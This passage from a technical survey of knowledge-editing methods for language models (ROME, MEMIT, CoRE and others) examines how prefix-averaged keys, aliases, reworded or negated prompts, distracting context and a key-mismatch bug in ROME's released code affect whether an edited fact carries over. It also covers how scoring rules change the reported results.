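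Yan and colleagues required the unedited model to recall the original fact, but they report no check that it could also answer under the new names, or that the names GPT-4o-mini supplied were correct. Some of these names may be descriptions, and describing Gazi University as a public university in Ankara would include the old answer in the question. Chen and colleagues check whether the model can recall the other facts needed to answer a multi-step question and temporarily add them if it can't, but they describe no such step for aliases. Cao and colleagues selected their 120 edits by the kinds of multi-step questions available, not by what the model could recall about the aliases.

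Wrong or unknown names could in principle account for ROME's entire 39-point drop on renamed subjects, so the drop can't be used to estimate the damage from key mismatch. ROME passed 96% of the filtered alias questions about random subjects in LLaMA-7B. If it did equally well on every name that LLaMA-2-7B knew and failed on all the others, an overall rate of 61% would mean that the model knew about 64% of GPT-4o-mini's names. That is plausible, since LLaMA-7B could answer 49% of the RippleEdits questions about random subjects and 87% of those about popular ones before any edit. The comparison is loose, because those questions include multi-step ones and the scoring rules differ.

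The wrong answers could help separate the explanations. If an alias receives almost none of the edit, the model should give its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found that the model had kept the original object in 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", a wrong object or unrelated text. However, these failures come from all six tests, and edited models rarely failed on aliases, so the sample probably contains few alias failures. A similar count for aliases alone would be more useful.

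Success on an alias is ambiguous too. The edit may have worked through a key in the middle of the name, as it could for "Prince Roger Nelson", or the answer may count as correct under a lenient scoring rule even though it mentions the new object only in passing. The most direct test would compute $\beta$ for each alias the unedited model demonstrably associates with the subject, then compare the values for aliases where the edit worked with those where it failed. None of the four papers reports this comparison.

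### Shared endings, new names and new tokens

"Republic of Slovenia" usually ends in the same token as the edited name, "Slovenia". "Holland" and "the Netherlands" can have similar keys only if the model connects the two names before the edited layer. ROME edits layer 5 in LLaMA-2-7B, so the model has only a few layers in which to connect them.

An edit should therefore carry over more strongly to an alias that has the same last token as the edited name than to one that shares no tokens with it. The four papers each report aliases as a single group, so their scores can't confirm or rule this out. Researchers could test it with little extra work by sorting the existing alias questions by whether the alias's last token matches that of the edited name.

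The name can also stay the same while its tokens change. A leading space, a capital letter or a typo can make the tokenizer split a name differently, and a typo often breaks a common word into several rare pieces. Writing the name in another script replaces all of its tokens, so the effect on the key should be closer to that of an unrelated alias than to that of a spelling variant.

None of the four papers tests any of these changes separately. Yan and colleagues ran only one token-level test, token shuffling, which reorders the tokens instead of replacing them in place, as a natural change of spelling does. UniEdit covers only English.

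Wikidata's alias lists contain such variants, mixed in with real alternative names. In one UniEdit edit, the alias for "transitional B cell" is "Transitional B cell". Another lists the painter Max Beckmann's aliases as "Max Beckman" (a misspelling), "Max Carl Friedrich Beckmann" (a longer form) and "m. beckmann" (a lower-case abbreviation). Cohen and colleagues checked 200 RippleEdits questions by hand and found that 1.5% were ungrammatical; these contained names in other languages. Alias scores on both benchmarks probably reflect some changes of spelling, case and language, in unknown proportions.

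ROME's prefixes cover only one change in how a name is tokenized, the presence or absence of a leading space, and they cover it unevenly. The public version of the code described earlier averages keys from 20 texts with a sampled prefix, where the name follows a space, and one text without a prefix. When the edit prompt begins with the name, as "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" does, only the text without a prefix has the name without a leading space. If the tokenizer treats the two versions of the name differently, 20 of the 21 keys come from the version with the space.

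Suppose the whitened keys for the two versions have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, the invented figure used earlier for an alias, and the prefixes have no other effect. By ROME's formula, the name after a space then receives 1.03 times the edit, and the name at the start of a text receives 0.36 times the edit. More prefixes of the same kind would lower the 0.36 towards 0.3. If the text without a prefix had half the total weight, both versions would receive the full edit.

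The real overlap is probably higher, since common names appear in both forms in the training data. ROME's original code would give different shares because it mixes prefixed and unprefixed keys. But in this example, the number of prefixes matters less than whether the sample contains enough of each version of the name.

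## Tests with reworded prompts and preceding text

CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name and change the words around it. Meng and colleagues measured ROME's paraphrase score at 96.4% over 7,500 test records in GPT-2 XL, up from 24.7% before editing, and at 99.1% over 2,000 records in GPT-J, up from 18.6%. MEMIT did about as well when Gupta and colleagues used it for single edits to the same two models. In LLaMA-2-7B, however, Yan and colleagues found CounterFact paraphrase scores of only 63.8% for ROME and 71.9% for MEMIT.

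Each zsRE record has one reworded question. For example, "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" becomes "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?". In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the edit questions, but on the reworded ones it scored lower than two editors trained on zsRE, which scored 90.0% and 99.3%.

### What a CounterFact paraphrase changes

Meng and colleagues took their wordings from ParaRel, a collection of hand-written sentence templates for each relation. They used one template for the edit prompt and two others for the paraphrases. Many paraphrases begin with a short piece of unrelated text.

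| Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Change before the name | Change after the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of Gazi University is in | The headquarter of Gazi University is located in | "headquarters" loses its "s" | "is in" becomes "is located in" |
| Anaal Nathrakh, that was created in | In Wardha he came in close contact with Mahatma Gandhi. Anaal Nathrakh was founded in | A sentence about Gandhi appears | "that was created in" becomes "was founded in" |
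| Ronan Keating from | (Leftover Wikipedia headings about an album by the singer Garou) Ronan Keating was developed in | The headings appear | "from" becomes "was developed in" |

The Wikipedia headings and the sentence about Gandhi can change the key, but the new words after the name can't, so they test only the value and the layers that use it. All three paraphrases change both parts of the prompt, so it's unclear which change caused a failure.

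Some templates also fit their subjects badly. "Was developed in" suits a product better than the singer Ronan Keating, so a wrong answer to that prompt is weak evidence about the edit.

### How the high and low scores can both be right

Meng and colleagues scored CounterFact by the comparison rule, and Yan and colleagues by the stricter top-prediction rule.

The comparison rule and the top-prediction rule could give very different results on the ROME paper's paraphrases. Meng and colleagues also report how far the new object's probability exceeded the old one's. In GPT-2 XL the average lead was 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompts but only 62.7 on the paraphrases. In GPT-J it fell from 99.4 to 74.1. An average of 62.7 could arise, for example, if the new object led by 94 points on two thirds of the paraphrases and by almost nothing on the rest. Nearly all the paraphrases could then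 pass the comparison rule, while a third could fail the top-prediction rule.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, scored the same edits in both ways. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, success on the edit prompts of the Wiki-CounterFact dataset was 90.1% by the comparison rule and 58.0% when every generated token had to match the new object. On CounterFact the two figures were much closer, at 98.0% and 93.4%. The scoring rule can therefore account for a gap as large as the one between the early and later paraphrase scores, although differences between the models probably contribute to that gap too.

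*Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses a third rule. The edited model writes up to 50 tokens, and the edit succeeds only if the text contains the new object and not the old one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the paraphrase score by this rule was 73.2% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 72.3% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 64.2% in GPT-J. IKE, the in-context method, scored 72.5% on paraphrases by the comparison rule and 0.3% by the third rule.

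The third rule also rejects some answers that look correct. After one edit changed Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch, the model answered "Dutch" but failed because it then listed French among the other languages he knows.

### Sentences chosen to bring back the old answer

The same paper, published in May 2025, introduced a benchmark called CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), which puts sentences related to the fact before the edit prompt. For instance, if an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, a sentence about the iPhone might come before "Tim Cook, who works for". CHED covers 21,782 of CounterFact's 21,919 edits.

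To find suitable words, the researchers collected every Wikidata entity directly linked to the subject, the old object or the new object. Filtering left 4.3 million of these neighbours, of which 117,894 were distinct. "English" appeared 10,664 times, while "Magic Johnson", a neighbour of Michael Jordan, appeared once. The researchers expected rare neighbours to distract the model more because they point to one particular entity.

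A pilot test with 1,000 MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct supported this. Success was 90.9% without context. It fell to 88.0% when the prompt followed sentences containing the old object's most common neighbours, and to 72.7% when it followed sentences containing the rarest ones.

The researchers then compared six ways of choosing the words on 5,000 samples. Their final method takes an entity's ten rarest neighbours and keeps the five most similar to it, measured by embeddings from BERT, an older language model. With words chosen this way for the old object, the success rate was 69.1%. This isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 90.9%, because the paper gives no rate without context for the larger sample. Picking five neighbours at random gave 71.7%, so the careful selection lowered the success rate only slightly more.

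GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words using each chosen word. It was instructed to lead naturally into the edit prompt without naming the subject or either object. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence for the old object, basketball, begins "FIBA regulates international competitions". Other sentences are less natural, such as one about the festivals of Karuwali, a neighbour of "Australia" in Wikidata, which precedes a prompt about Ronan Keating's country of origin.

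GPT-4o mini rated how well the sentences and prompts fit together at 3.4 out of 5 on average, so CHED is better as a stress test than as a sample of ordinary conversation. It also has a second set of sentences that directly name the subject, the old object or the new object.

The main experiment included 1,000 edits with each method. The table gives success rates in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured by the 50-token rule. PMET is a variant of MEMIT, JEEP is the method from "Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion", and FT-M trains the weights of a single layer on the new answer.

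| Method | No context | Subject's neighbour | Old object's neighbour | New object's neighbour | Old object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 82.2% | 72.7% | 88.0% | 46.4% |
| PMET | 79.1% | 65.7% | 57.6% | 76.3% | 36.0% |
| JEEP | 73.5% | 65.2% | 56.0% | 72.1% | 35.9% |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| FT-M | 73.7% | 67.1% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 67.0% |

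Neighbours of the old object reduced success the most for every method in the table. MEMIT's success fell by similar amounts in the other two models, from 86.5% to 71.0% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 92.8% to 69.3% in GPT-J.

Adding a sentence that names the old object before the prompt halved MEMIT's success in Llama-3. Part of this drop may come from the scoring rule, because a word like "basketball" is more likely to appear in the next 50 tokens if it has just appeared in the context. The same tendency raises the score when the context names the new object. MEMIT then succeeded in 93.6% of cases, but the unedited model was also scored as successful in 40.1%.

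EMMET ruined the model, although it looks the most robust. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 74.5% to 0.9%, and specificity fell from 48.1% to 14.7%. A model that gives the new objects even for unrelated subjects will also give them after a distracting sentence.

### Context in the user's turn

Much of the context in a chat comes from the user, so *Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* tests the same sentences in the user's turn, with the model continuing the edit prompt as its own reply. It compares this with plain text without chat formatting, which it describes as the model's own context. A true assistant turn would also have chat formatting, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the format.

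With the old object's neighbours, MEMIT's success rate in Llama-3 was 86.5% in plain text and 73.9% in the user's turn. This test checked only the first ten generated tokens, so the old object had fewer tokens in which to reappear. That probably explains why the plain-text figure is higher than the 72.7% in the table.

The researchers suspect that training on conversations makes models pay more attention to what users write. But completely random sentences also did more harm in the user's turn, with success falling from 92.4% to 87.4%. About 5 of the 12.6 points lost with distracting sentences may therefore be unrelated to the distracting word. Chat formatting adds tokens before the subject's name, so it could also change the key.

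### A shifted key or a distracting word?

A CHED sentence could make an edit fail by changing the key. The edit could also fail because attention in later layers brings back the old answer, as Xie and colleagues found with prefixes that mention that answer.

Most of the drop in edit success on CHED comes from a single word in the preceding text, a neighbour of the old object. Neighbours alone lowered MEMIT's success to 73.2%, almost the same as the 72.7% with full sentences. When the preceding text was in the user's turn, replacing the neighbour with a random word raised success from 73.9% to 85.2%, close to the 87.4% with completely random sentences.

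The old object's neighbours do more harm than the subject's neighbours, which suggests that these words make the old answer more likely. One word can also change the key, but if that were the main problem, there would be no obvious reason for this difference.

The researchers averaged the last token's attention to each word of the context over all layers and heads, then counted how often the neighbour received the most. By chance this would happen in 21% of cases. Neighbours of the old object received the most attention in 62% of cases in the unedited Llama-3 and in 59% after MEMIT. Random words did so in 41% and 45% of cases in the same two models.

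Neighbours of the new object attracted even more attention, ranking first in 69% of cases after MEMIT, but did far less damage. Attention to the context is evidently harmful only when it leads back to the old answer. The researchers measured attention from the last token of the prompt, not from the subject's name, so the results can't show how much the word changed the key. They also did not block the attention to see whether the edit recovered.

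Another of their measurements fits a shifted key better. They ran each edit with 15 CHED contexts and compared the hidden states at the last subject token. These states were further apart after editing with MEMIT than before, especially in the later layers. If every context received the same share of the edit, the update would add the same vector each time and the distances at the edited layer wouldn't change, whereas unequal shares would push the states apart. But nonlinear processing in the later layers could also push them apart, even with equal shares.

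Both causes probably contribute, but attention to the distracting word seems to matter more. MEMIT still succeeded in 92% to 95% of cases when random sentences preceded the prompt in plain text. Short unrelated text therefore seems to do little harm, however much it changes the key. Even the 512-token passages that Yan and colleagues used lowered MEMIT's success on CounterFact by only about 7 points.

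MEMIT's success in the same model was 18 points lower on the ordinary CounterFact paraphrases than on the edit prompts. If short unrelated text does so little harm, most of that loss probably comes from the new words after the name, which don't change the key. The comparison is rough, because the paraphrases begin with odd fragments of text and the random-sentence test checked fewer generated tokens.

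### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

An edit can also take effect where it shouldn't. The prompts "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" have the same key, since they differ only after the name. An edit that changes her language from French to English therefore has the same effect at her name in both prompts, and only the later layers can account for the word "not".

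In October 2025, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, EMMET, PMET and AlphaEdit. They wrote 2,000 facts from each of four datasets into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in batches of 100. After editing, they added "not" to the prompts and counted how often the models still gave the new object.

They also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence ("is not English") and asking without "not". In another test, the model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. The table gives MEMIT's results in Llama-3, counting only exact matches except in the last column.

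| Dataset | New object after the edit prompt | New object after adding "not" | Edited with "not", new object without it | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |

Reversed edits are the clearest case. A model edited with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", yet on CounterFact this kind of error occurred 81.5% of the time. This happens because MEMIT optimizes a vector to make "English" probable after "is not", and nothing in the loss requires a different answer after "is". The same key then returns that vector for both prompts.

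The results for the added "not" are harder to interpret. Darrieux's mother tongue was French, so "English" is a true and natural way to finish "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and an unedited model might often write it too. Liu, Xu and colleagues report no figures for unedited models, so it's unclear how many of the wrong answers the edits caused.

On Wiki-CounterFact, the Llama-3 models gave the new object after "not" in only 4% to 8% of cases, depending on the method, although the paper describes all nine methods as collapsing on all four datasets. By the comparison rule, the new object was still more probable than the old one on 76% to 81% of these prompts, so some other word must usually have been the most probable. The later layers can evidently change the answer in response to "not", even though the edited matrix can't. It is unclear why they did so much more often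 on this dataset.

The true-or-false test shows a different problem, which is that the edit has too little effect. ROME and MEMIT look for a value that makes the model output "English", but that value won't necessarily make it output "True" when the prompt contains the new fact. Qwen2.5 did worse than Llama-3 on this test. It answered "True" for 37.3% of the new facts MEMIT inserted from CounterFact and 13.6% of those from Wiki-CounterFact.

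These rates are probably too low. The researchers excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false afterwards. So a statement the model already accepted could count as a failure but not as a success. In this test, the instructions also come before the subject's name, so a changed key may explain some of the failures.

Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that editing exploits shortcuts in the network, much as an adversarial attack uses meaningless noise to change an image classifier's answer. The negation results don't require such a broad explanation. An optimizer given only one wording isn't pushed toward a value that works differently for its negation. Averaging over prefixes doesn't change this, because text before the name doesn't distinguish "is" from "is not". Adding negated prompts to the loss might help.

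### Several edits to one subject

Because the key identifies the subject but not the question, edits to different facts about one subject also compete. Suppose ROME first changes Slovenia's continent and then its capital, using the same key $k_*$ both times. After the second update, with $v_2$ as its value,

$$\hat W_2 k_* = v_2,$$

whatever value the first edit wrote. The new continent survives only if $v_2$ happens to encode it as well as the new capital. (In a batch, MEMIT instead compromises between the two values, as it did for the facts about John Smith.)

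CounterFact is poorly suited to detecting this because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* therefore introduced the S2RKE dataset, which has 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject.

In a first experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits fixed while varying how many were about the same subject. Efficacy and the paraphrase score both fell as the number of facts per subject rose from one to two to three. Locality stayed the same, as expected, because its prompts are about other subjects.

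They then compared six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits were about one subject than when each was about a different one. Fine-tuning and two other methods showed little difference. This doesn't make them better suited to same-subject edits, since the success rate of a method that seldom works even with different subjects has less room to fall.

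Another test compared scores for the first edit in a series when the last edit concerned the same subject and when it concerned a different one. The researchers repeated each condition 30 times with different facts. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. Later edits therefore damage earlier ones, and the problem is not just that facts about one subject are harder to write.

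The damage should be smaller when the two edit prompts have different text before the name. "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" starts with the name, while "The capital of Slovenia is" has three words before it, so their keys can differ. If they do, the second edit replaces only part of what the first one wrote. But the same difference in keys would also make the first edit less effective on a question worded like the second prompt.

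## Experiments that vary the prefixes used for editing

While developing ROME, Meng and colleagues compared four sets of prefixes. For each set, they report a single score, the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase score and locality on CounterFact.

| Sampled prefixes | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1 |
| Ten of 5 tokens, ten of 10 tokens (the default) | 89.2 |
| The default plus ten of 50 tokens | 89.3 |
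| Thirty of 5 tokens, thirty of 10 tokens | 89.2 |

Adding 20 short prefixes raised the score by 3.1 points, and tripling their number did not raise it further. The invented example of averaging had the same pattern, with most of the gain coming from the first few prefixes. The gain looks small because the score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and locality scores. ROME's efficacy in GPT-2 XL is close to 100% and its locality is about 76%. If neither changed, the paraphrase score without prefixes must have been about 86%, ten points below the 96.4% that ROME achieves with them.

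The trial with 50-token prefixes is weak evidence about long contexts, because CounterFact's prompts have at most a short piece of text before the name. Long contexts can weaken MEMIT's edits. *EAMET* (2025), which introduces another batch editing method, tested 200 CounterFact edits per model with prefixes of 5 to 200 tokens before the test prompts. With 200-token prefixes, MEMIT's efficacy fell from 84.75% to 66.50% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 94.2% to 82.25% in DeepSeek-7B, but by only about 4 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Editing with longer prefixes might reduce these losses.

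These trials also can't separate the prefixes' effect on the key from their effect on the value, because ROME uses the same prefixes for both. Prefixes can also help an editor that doesn't average keys. *WISE* (2024) trains extra weights on the new facts and uses random prefixes as additional training text. After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, leaving out the prefixes lowered success by 0.15 on the edit prompts and 0.17 on reworded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

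Averaging the key is still common. *SUIT* (2025) does it to improve "the generalization of the key vector", and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes ROME's key as an average over diverse prefixes.

### Two different keys in one update

An error in ROME's released code led to a better test of the key. Two groups found it independently: Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*. The ROME paper derives the first of these two updates, but the code computes the second:

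$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad \Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_u}.$$

Here $k_u$ is the unprefixed key, which the model computes from the edit prompt alone. The code uses the averaged key in the row, but the unprefixed key in the column and the denominator.

The first denominator is the squared length of $k_*$ in whitened coordinates, so it is small only if the key is short. The second is the whitened similarity of two different keys, which can be close to zero even when both keys are long. In the two-entry example, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(9,1)$ and $k_* = (1,1)$, if the unprefixed key is $(1, -0.1)$, the correct denominator is $1/9 + 1 = 10/9$, while the code's is $1/9 - 1/10 = 1/90$, which is 100 times too small.

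The share $\beta$ helps to show what this does to the model. Let $\beta_u$ be the share of the correct edit that the unprefixed key would receive. For any test key $k$, the released code adds

$$\Delta_{code}\,k = \frac{\beta}{\beta_u}\,(v_* - Wk_u).$$

At the unprefixed key this fraction is 1, so the edited matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the bare edit prompt. But every other key receives $1/\beta_u$ times its usual share of the correction. If $\beta_u$ is 0.8, the same name after a typical prefix receives 1.25 times the correction, which may do little harm. If $\beta_u$ is 0.004, it receives 250 times the correction, and an unrelated word with a usual share of only 0.01 receives 2.5 times the correction, so the edit disrupts ordinary text throughout.

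Yang and colleagues studied CounterFact facts for which a single ROME edit ruins the model and compared them with 1,000 random facts from the rest of the dataset. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, collapse cases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
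| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Worst perplexity, ordinary edits | 74.3 | 50.8 | 36.7 |
| Worst perplexity, collapse cases | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Worst perplexity, collapse cases, averaged key throughout | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |

In GPT-2 XL the denominator was 240 times smaller in the collapse cases, while the numerator was only about twice as large. Dividing the averages gives an update roughly 500 times the usual size. (The paper's appendix lists an even higher worst perplexity for GPT-2 XL's collapse cases, 179,186, so 26,085 is not a firm maximum.)

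The last row of the table is for C-ROME (Consistent-ROME), which uses the averaged key everywhere in the update. Perplexity stayed within three points of its original level. C-ROME changes only which key enters the formula, so this experiment isolates the mismatch between the two keys as the cause of the collapse.

Gupta and colleagues reached the same diagnosis with a different experiment. They made 5,000 single edits to GPT-J and measured the size of each update and how varied the words in the edited model's output were. The edits fell into two clusters. Those in one cluster had far larger updates and damaged the model, and a typical model edited this way repeated a single word. The group's corrected version of ROME, r-ROME, makes the same change as C-ROME and reduced the size of the updates by orders of magnitude.

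### Names at the very start of a prompt

Most edits don't cause collapse despite the error, so the two keys must usually be fairly similar. In nearly all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Without a prefix, that token has no earlier text to attend to. The sampled prefixes move the subject to a later position, where the model computes a very different key.

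Yang and colleagues checked that the names' position in the prompt was responsible, rather than the names themselves. When they plotted keys from GPT-2 XL in two dimensions, the keys for the first tokens of ordinary prompts had the same abnormal distribution as those for the collapse cases. Putting random text in front of the collapse prompts moved their keys in among the normal ones.

The keys of first tokens also lie closer together than those of later tokens. In GPT-2 XL's edited layer, their average distance from their common centre was 0.578, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The two groups were about equally spread out until layer 8, after which the first tokens' keys moved closer together. A first token's key may therefore contain little information about which name the prompt starts with.

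In the earlier example of names with and without a leading space, giving the unprefixed text half the total weight let both versions of the name receive the full edit. That repair does not work here. First-token keys hardly differ from one text to another, so an average that covered the first-token key of one name might also cover the first token of almost any other text.

The reason first tokens behave differently is only partly clear. One factor seems to be that the first token can attend only to itself, since Yang and colleagues found no comparable difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions. Position embeddings, which mark a token's place in the text, also contribute in some models. Giving the first token the position embedding of the second reduced the average perplexity of GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 19,878 to 1,398, but hardly helped in GPT-J. The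 reverse change caused GPT-2 XL to collapse after some ordinary edits but did not harm GPT-J.

Llama models avoid the problem because their tokenizer puts a special marker at the beginning of every text. The marker acts as a permanent one-token prefix, so the first word of the prompt starts at the second token. LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse under the edits that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse, but all three did when Yang and colleagues removed the marker. The keys of first tokens contracted in GPT-2 XL but not in these three models, so contraction can't be necessary for the collapse.

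The same explanation accounts for a difference between datasets. Gupta and Anumanchipalli report on the project page for *Rebuilding ROME* that ROME collapsed with CounterFact edits but not with zsRE edits. The zsRE prompts are questions, so the subject rarely comes first.

LLaMA-2-7B also collapses after edits to 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is that the model treats the first full stop in a text differently from later ones. ROME's public code puts a full stop after every sampled prefix, so the subject's full stop is usually the first only when there is no prefix. The keys computed with and without a prefix could therefore diverge, but nobody appears to have tested this.

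### When the corrected edit misses its own prompt

C-ROME stopped the models from collapsing, but most of its edits in the collapse cases failed. Yang and colleagues attributed these failures to the test prompt, which had no prefix and so still produced the abnormal key. They repeated the test with one of the editing prefixes before the prompt.

| Model | Efficacy, bare prompt | Efficacy, with a prefix | Paraphrase score, bare prompt | Paraphrase score, with a prefix |
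|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100% | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% | 30.8% | 32.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18.7% | 91.3% | 12.7% | 29.4% |

This is strong evidence that a mismatched key can make an edit fail, because the weights, the name and the question are the same in both efficacy columns and only the text before the name differs. If the averaged keys in GPT-2 XL's collapse cases have about the same whitened length as in ordinary edits, the denominators imply that the bare prompt receives about 0.04/9.60, or 0.4%, of the edit. With this rough estimate, the formula predicts that the edit will fail on almost every bare prompt, as it did in the experiment.

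A prefix can also affect the answer through later layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the key completely. But an unsuitable value is unlikely to explain the failures, because ROME's public code optimizes the value on a set of texts that includes the bare prompt.

The test is also favourable, since the average share over the editing prefixes is always exactly 1. Other prefixes would probably work for these names, because almost any text moves them out of the first position, but that would not show that the edit works equally well after all kinds of text. It is also impractical to ask users to add a random sentence whenever a prompt starts with an edited name.

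The prefix hardly changed the paraphrase scores of the two GPT models. Many CounterFact paraphrases already begin with unrelated text, so the name is not the first token and an extra prefix makes little difference. This would also explain why GPT-2 XL scored higher on paraphrases than on the bare edit prompts, when paraphrase scores are usually lower. The remaining paraphrase failures probably have more to do with the words after the name.

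Even for ordinary edits, whose keys are not abnormal, C-ROME scored only 41.9% on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, 50.0% in GPT-J and 46.7% in LLaMA-2-7B, although its efficacy on the same facts was between 92% and 99.8%.

### Averaged keys compared with unprefixed keys

Gupta and colleagues fixed the collapse with both r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout, and p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key throughout. They describe changing only the keys in the update, so the search for the value presumably kept its prefixes in both versions. If so, comparing the two isolates the effect of averaging the key.

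The table shows results for 5,000 single CounterFact edits in each model, scored by the comparison rule, and the new object's average lead over the old one.

| Model | Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Lead on paraphrases (points) | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME as released | 99.9% | 96.4% | 62.2 | 75.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | r-ROME (averaged) | 99.0% | 95.8% | 59.7 | 76.4% |
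| GPT-2 XL | p-ROME (unprefixed) | 99.7% | 88.7% | 46.6 | 76.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME as released | 99.9% | 96.3% | 71.6 | 75.8% |
| GPT-J | r-ROME (averaged) | 99.7% | 99.1% | 70.9 | 80.6% |
| GPT-J | p-ROME (unprefixed) | 99.9% | 97.0% | 63.0 | 80.0% |

Averaging the key raised the paraphrase score by 7 points in GPT-2 XL and 2 points in GPT-J, and increased the lead on paraphrases by 13 and 8 points, respectively. Locality hardly changed, so averaging did more than strengthen the edit for every subject.

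Averaging slightly reduced the new object's lead on the edit prompt itself, from 97.7 points with p-ROME to 93.4 with r-ROME in GPT-2 XL, and from 99.4 to 97.8 in GPT-J. The algebra predicts this drop, because p-ROME returns the exact value for the bare prompt, while r-ROME returns it for an average that the bare prompt only resembles.

Comparison with the first trials suggests how much of the benefit comes from the key. In GPT-2 XL the overall score was 86.1 without prefixes, 87.2 for p-ROME and 89.2 for r-ROME. If p-ROME kept the prefixes in its value search, the prefixes added about one point through the value and two through the key. This split is only approximate because the scores come from different samples and two research groups.

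According to the paper's abstract, r-ROME generalizes better than the released ROME, but the paper's results support this only in GPT-J. Even there the gain is doubtful, because Meng and colleagues had already measured the original at 99.1% on GPT-J's paraphrases, the same as r-ROME. In both models, the released version has a slightly larger lead on paraphrases. This would be expected if its mismatched denominator makes most edits a little too strong.

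The scoring rule again matters more than the version of ROME. C-ROME and r-ROME make the same correction, but in GPT-2 XL, C-ROME scores 41.9% on paraphrases of ordinary edits and r-ROME scores 95.8%. Gupta and colleagues score r-ROME with the lenient comparison rule, while Yang and colleagues score C-ROME with metrics from another study, which probably require the new object to be the model's top answer. So even with an averaged key, the edited model still fails to give the new answer on many paraphrases.

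Correcting the keys matters far more when edits accumulate. After 5,000 sequential edits to one GPT-J model, the paraphrase score was 59.1% for the released code, 96.2% for r-ROME and 94.1% for p-ROME. Consistent keys prevented the sudden collapse in both r-ROME and p-ROME, and r-ROME's averaging added only two points. Averaging didn't clearly protect the models' other abilities. By the end of the sequence, p-ROME had preserved performance on other language tasks better than r-ROME in GPT-J, but worse in GPT-2 XL.

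None of these tests changes the subject's name. Yan and colleagues did test aliases, and r-ROME did slightly worse on them than ROME, so correcting the mismatch did not help. This is expected because both updates use the same row, $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, and differ only in the column and the denominator. The correction rescales the edit for all names without bringing any alias closer to the edited name. Finding out whether averaging itself helps with aliases would require testing p-ROME on them too.

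### Prefixes that mention the fact

Meng and colleagues varied the length and number of prefixes but not their subject matter. *Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* introduces CoRE (Context Robust Editing), which keeps MEMIT's procedure but makes the prefixes relevant to the edit. For Slovenia, each prefix would be a sentence containing "Slovenia", "Europe" or "Antarctica". CoRE uses 15 sentences per fact, five for each of the subject, the old object and the new object.

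The researchers chose these words after measuring how much different prefixes change the internal vectors they call value vectors. In the third MLP layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 1,000 facts, prefix sentences built from the subject and objects made these vectors vary much more than MEMIT's generic prefixes did.

The researchers settled on 15 sentences because using more, up to 18, didn't increase the variation much. But variation doesn't show how many prefixes an average needs, because the average of a set of vectors becomes more stable as the set grows, even if their spread doesn't increase. Meng and colleagues' flat scores better support adding only a few prefixes.

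CoRE's second change is a penalty in the value search. For each layer in a chosen range above the edited one, it compares the hidden states $h_i$ that the model computes after the different prefixes, and adds

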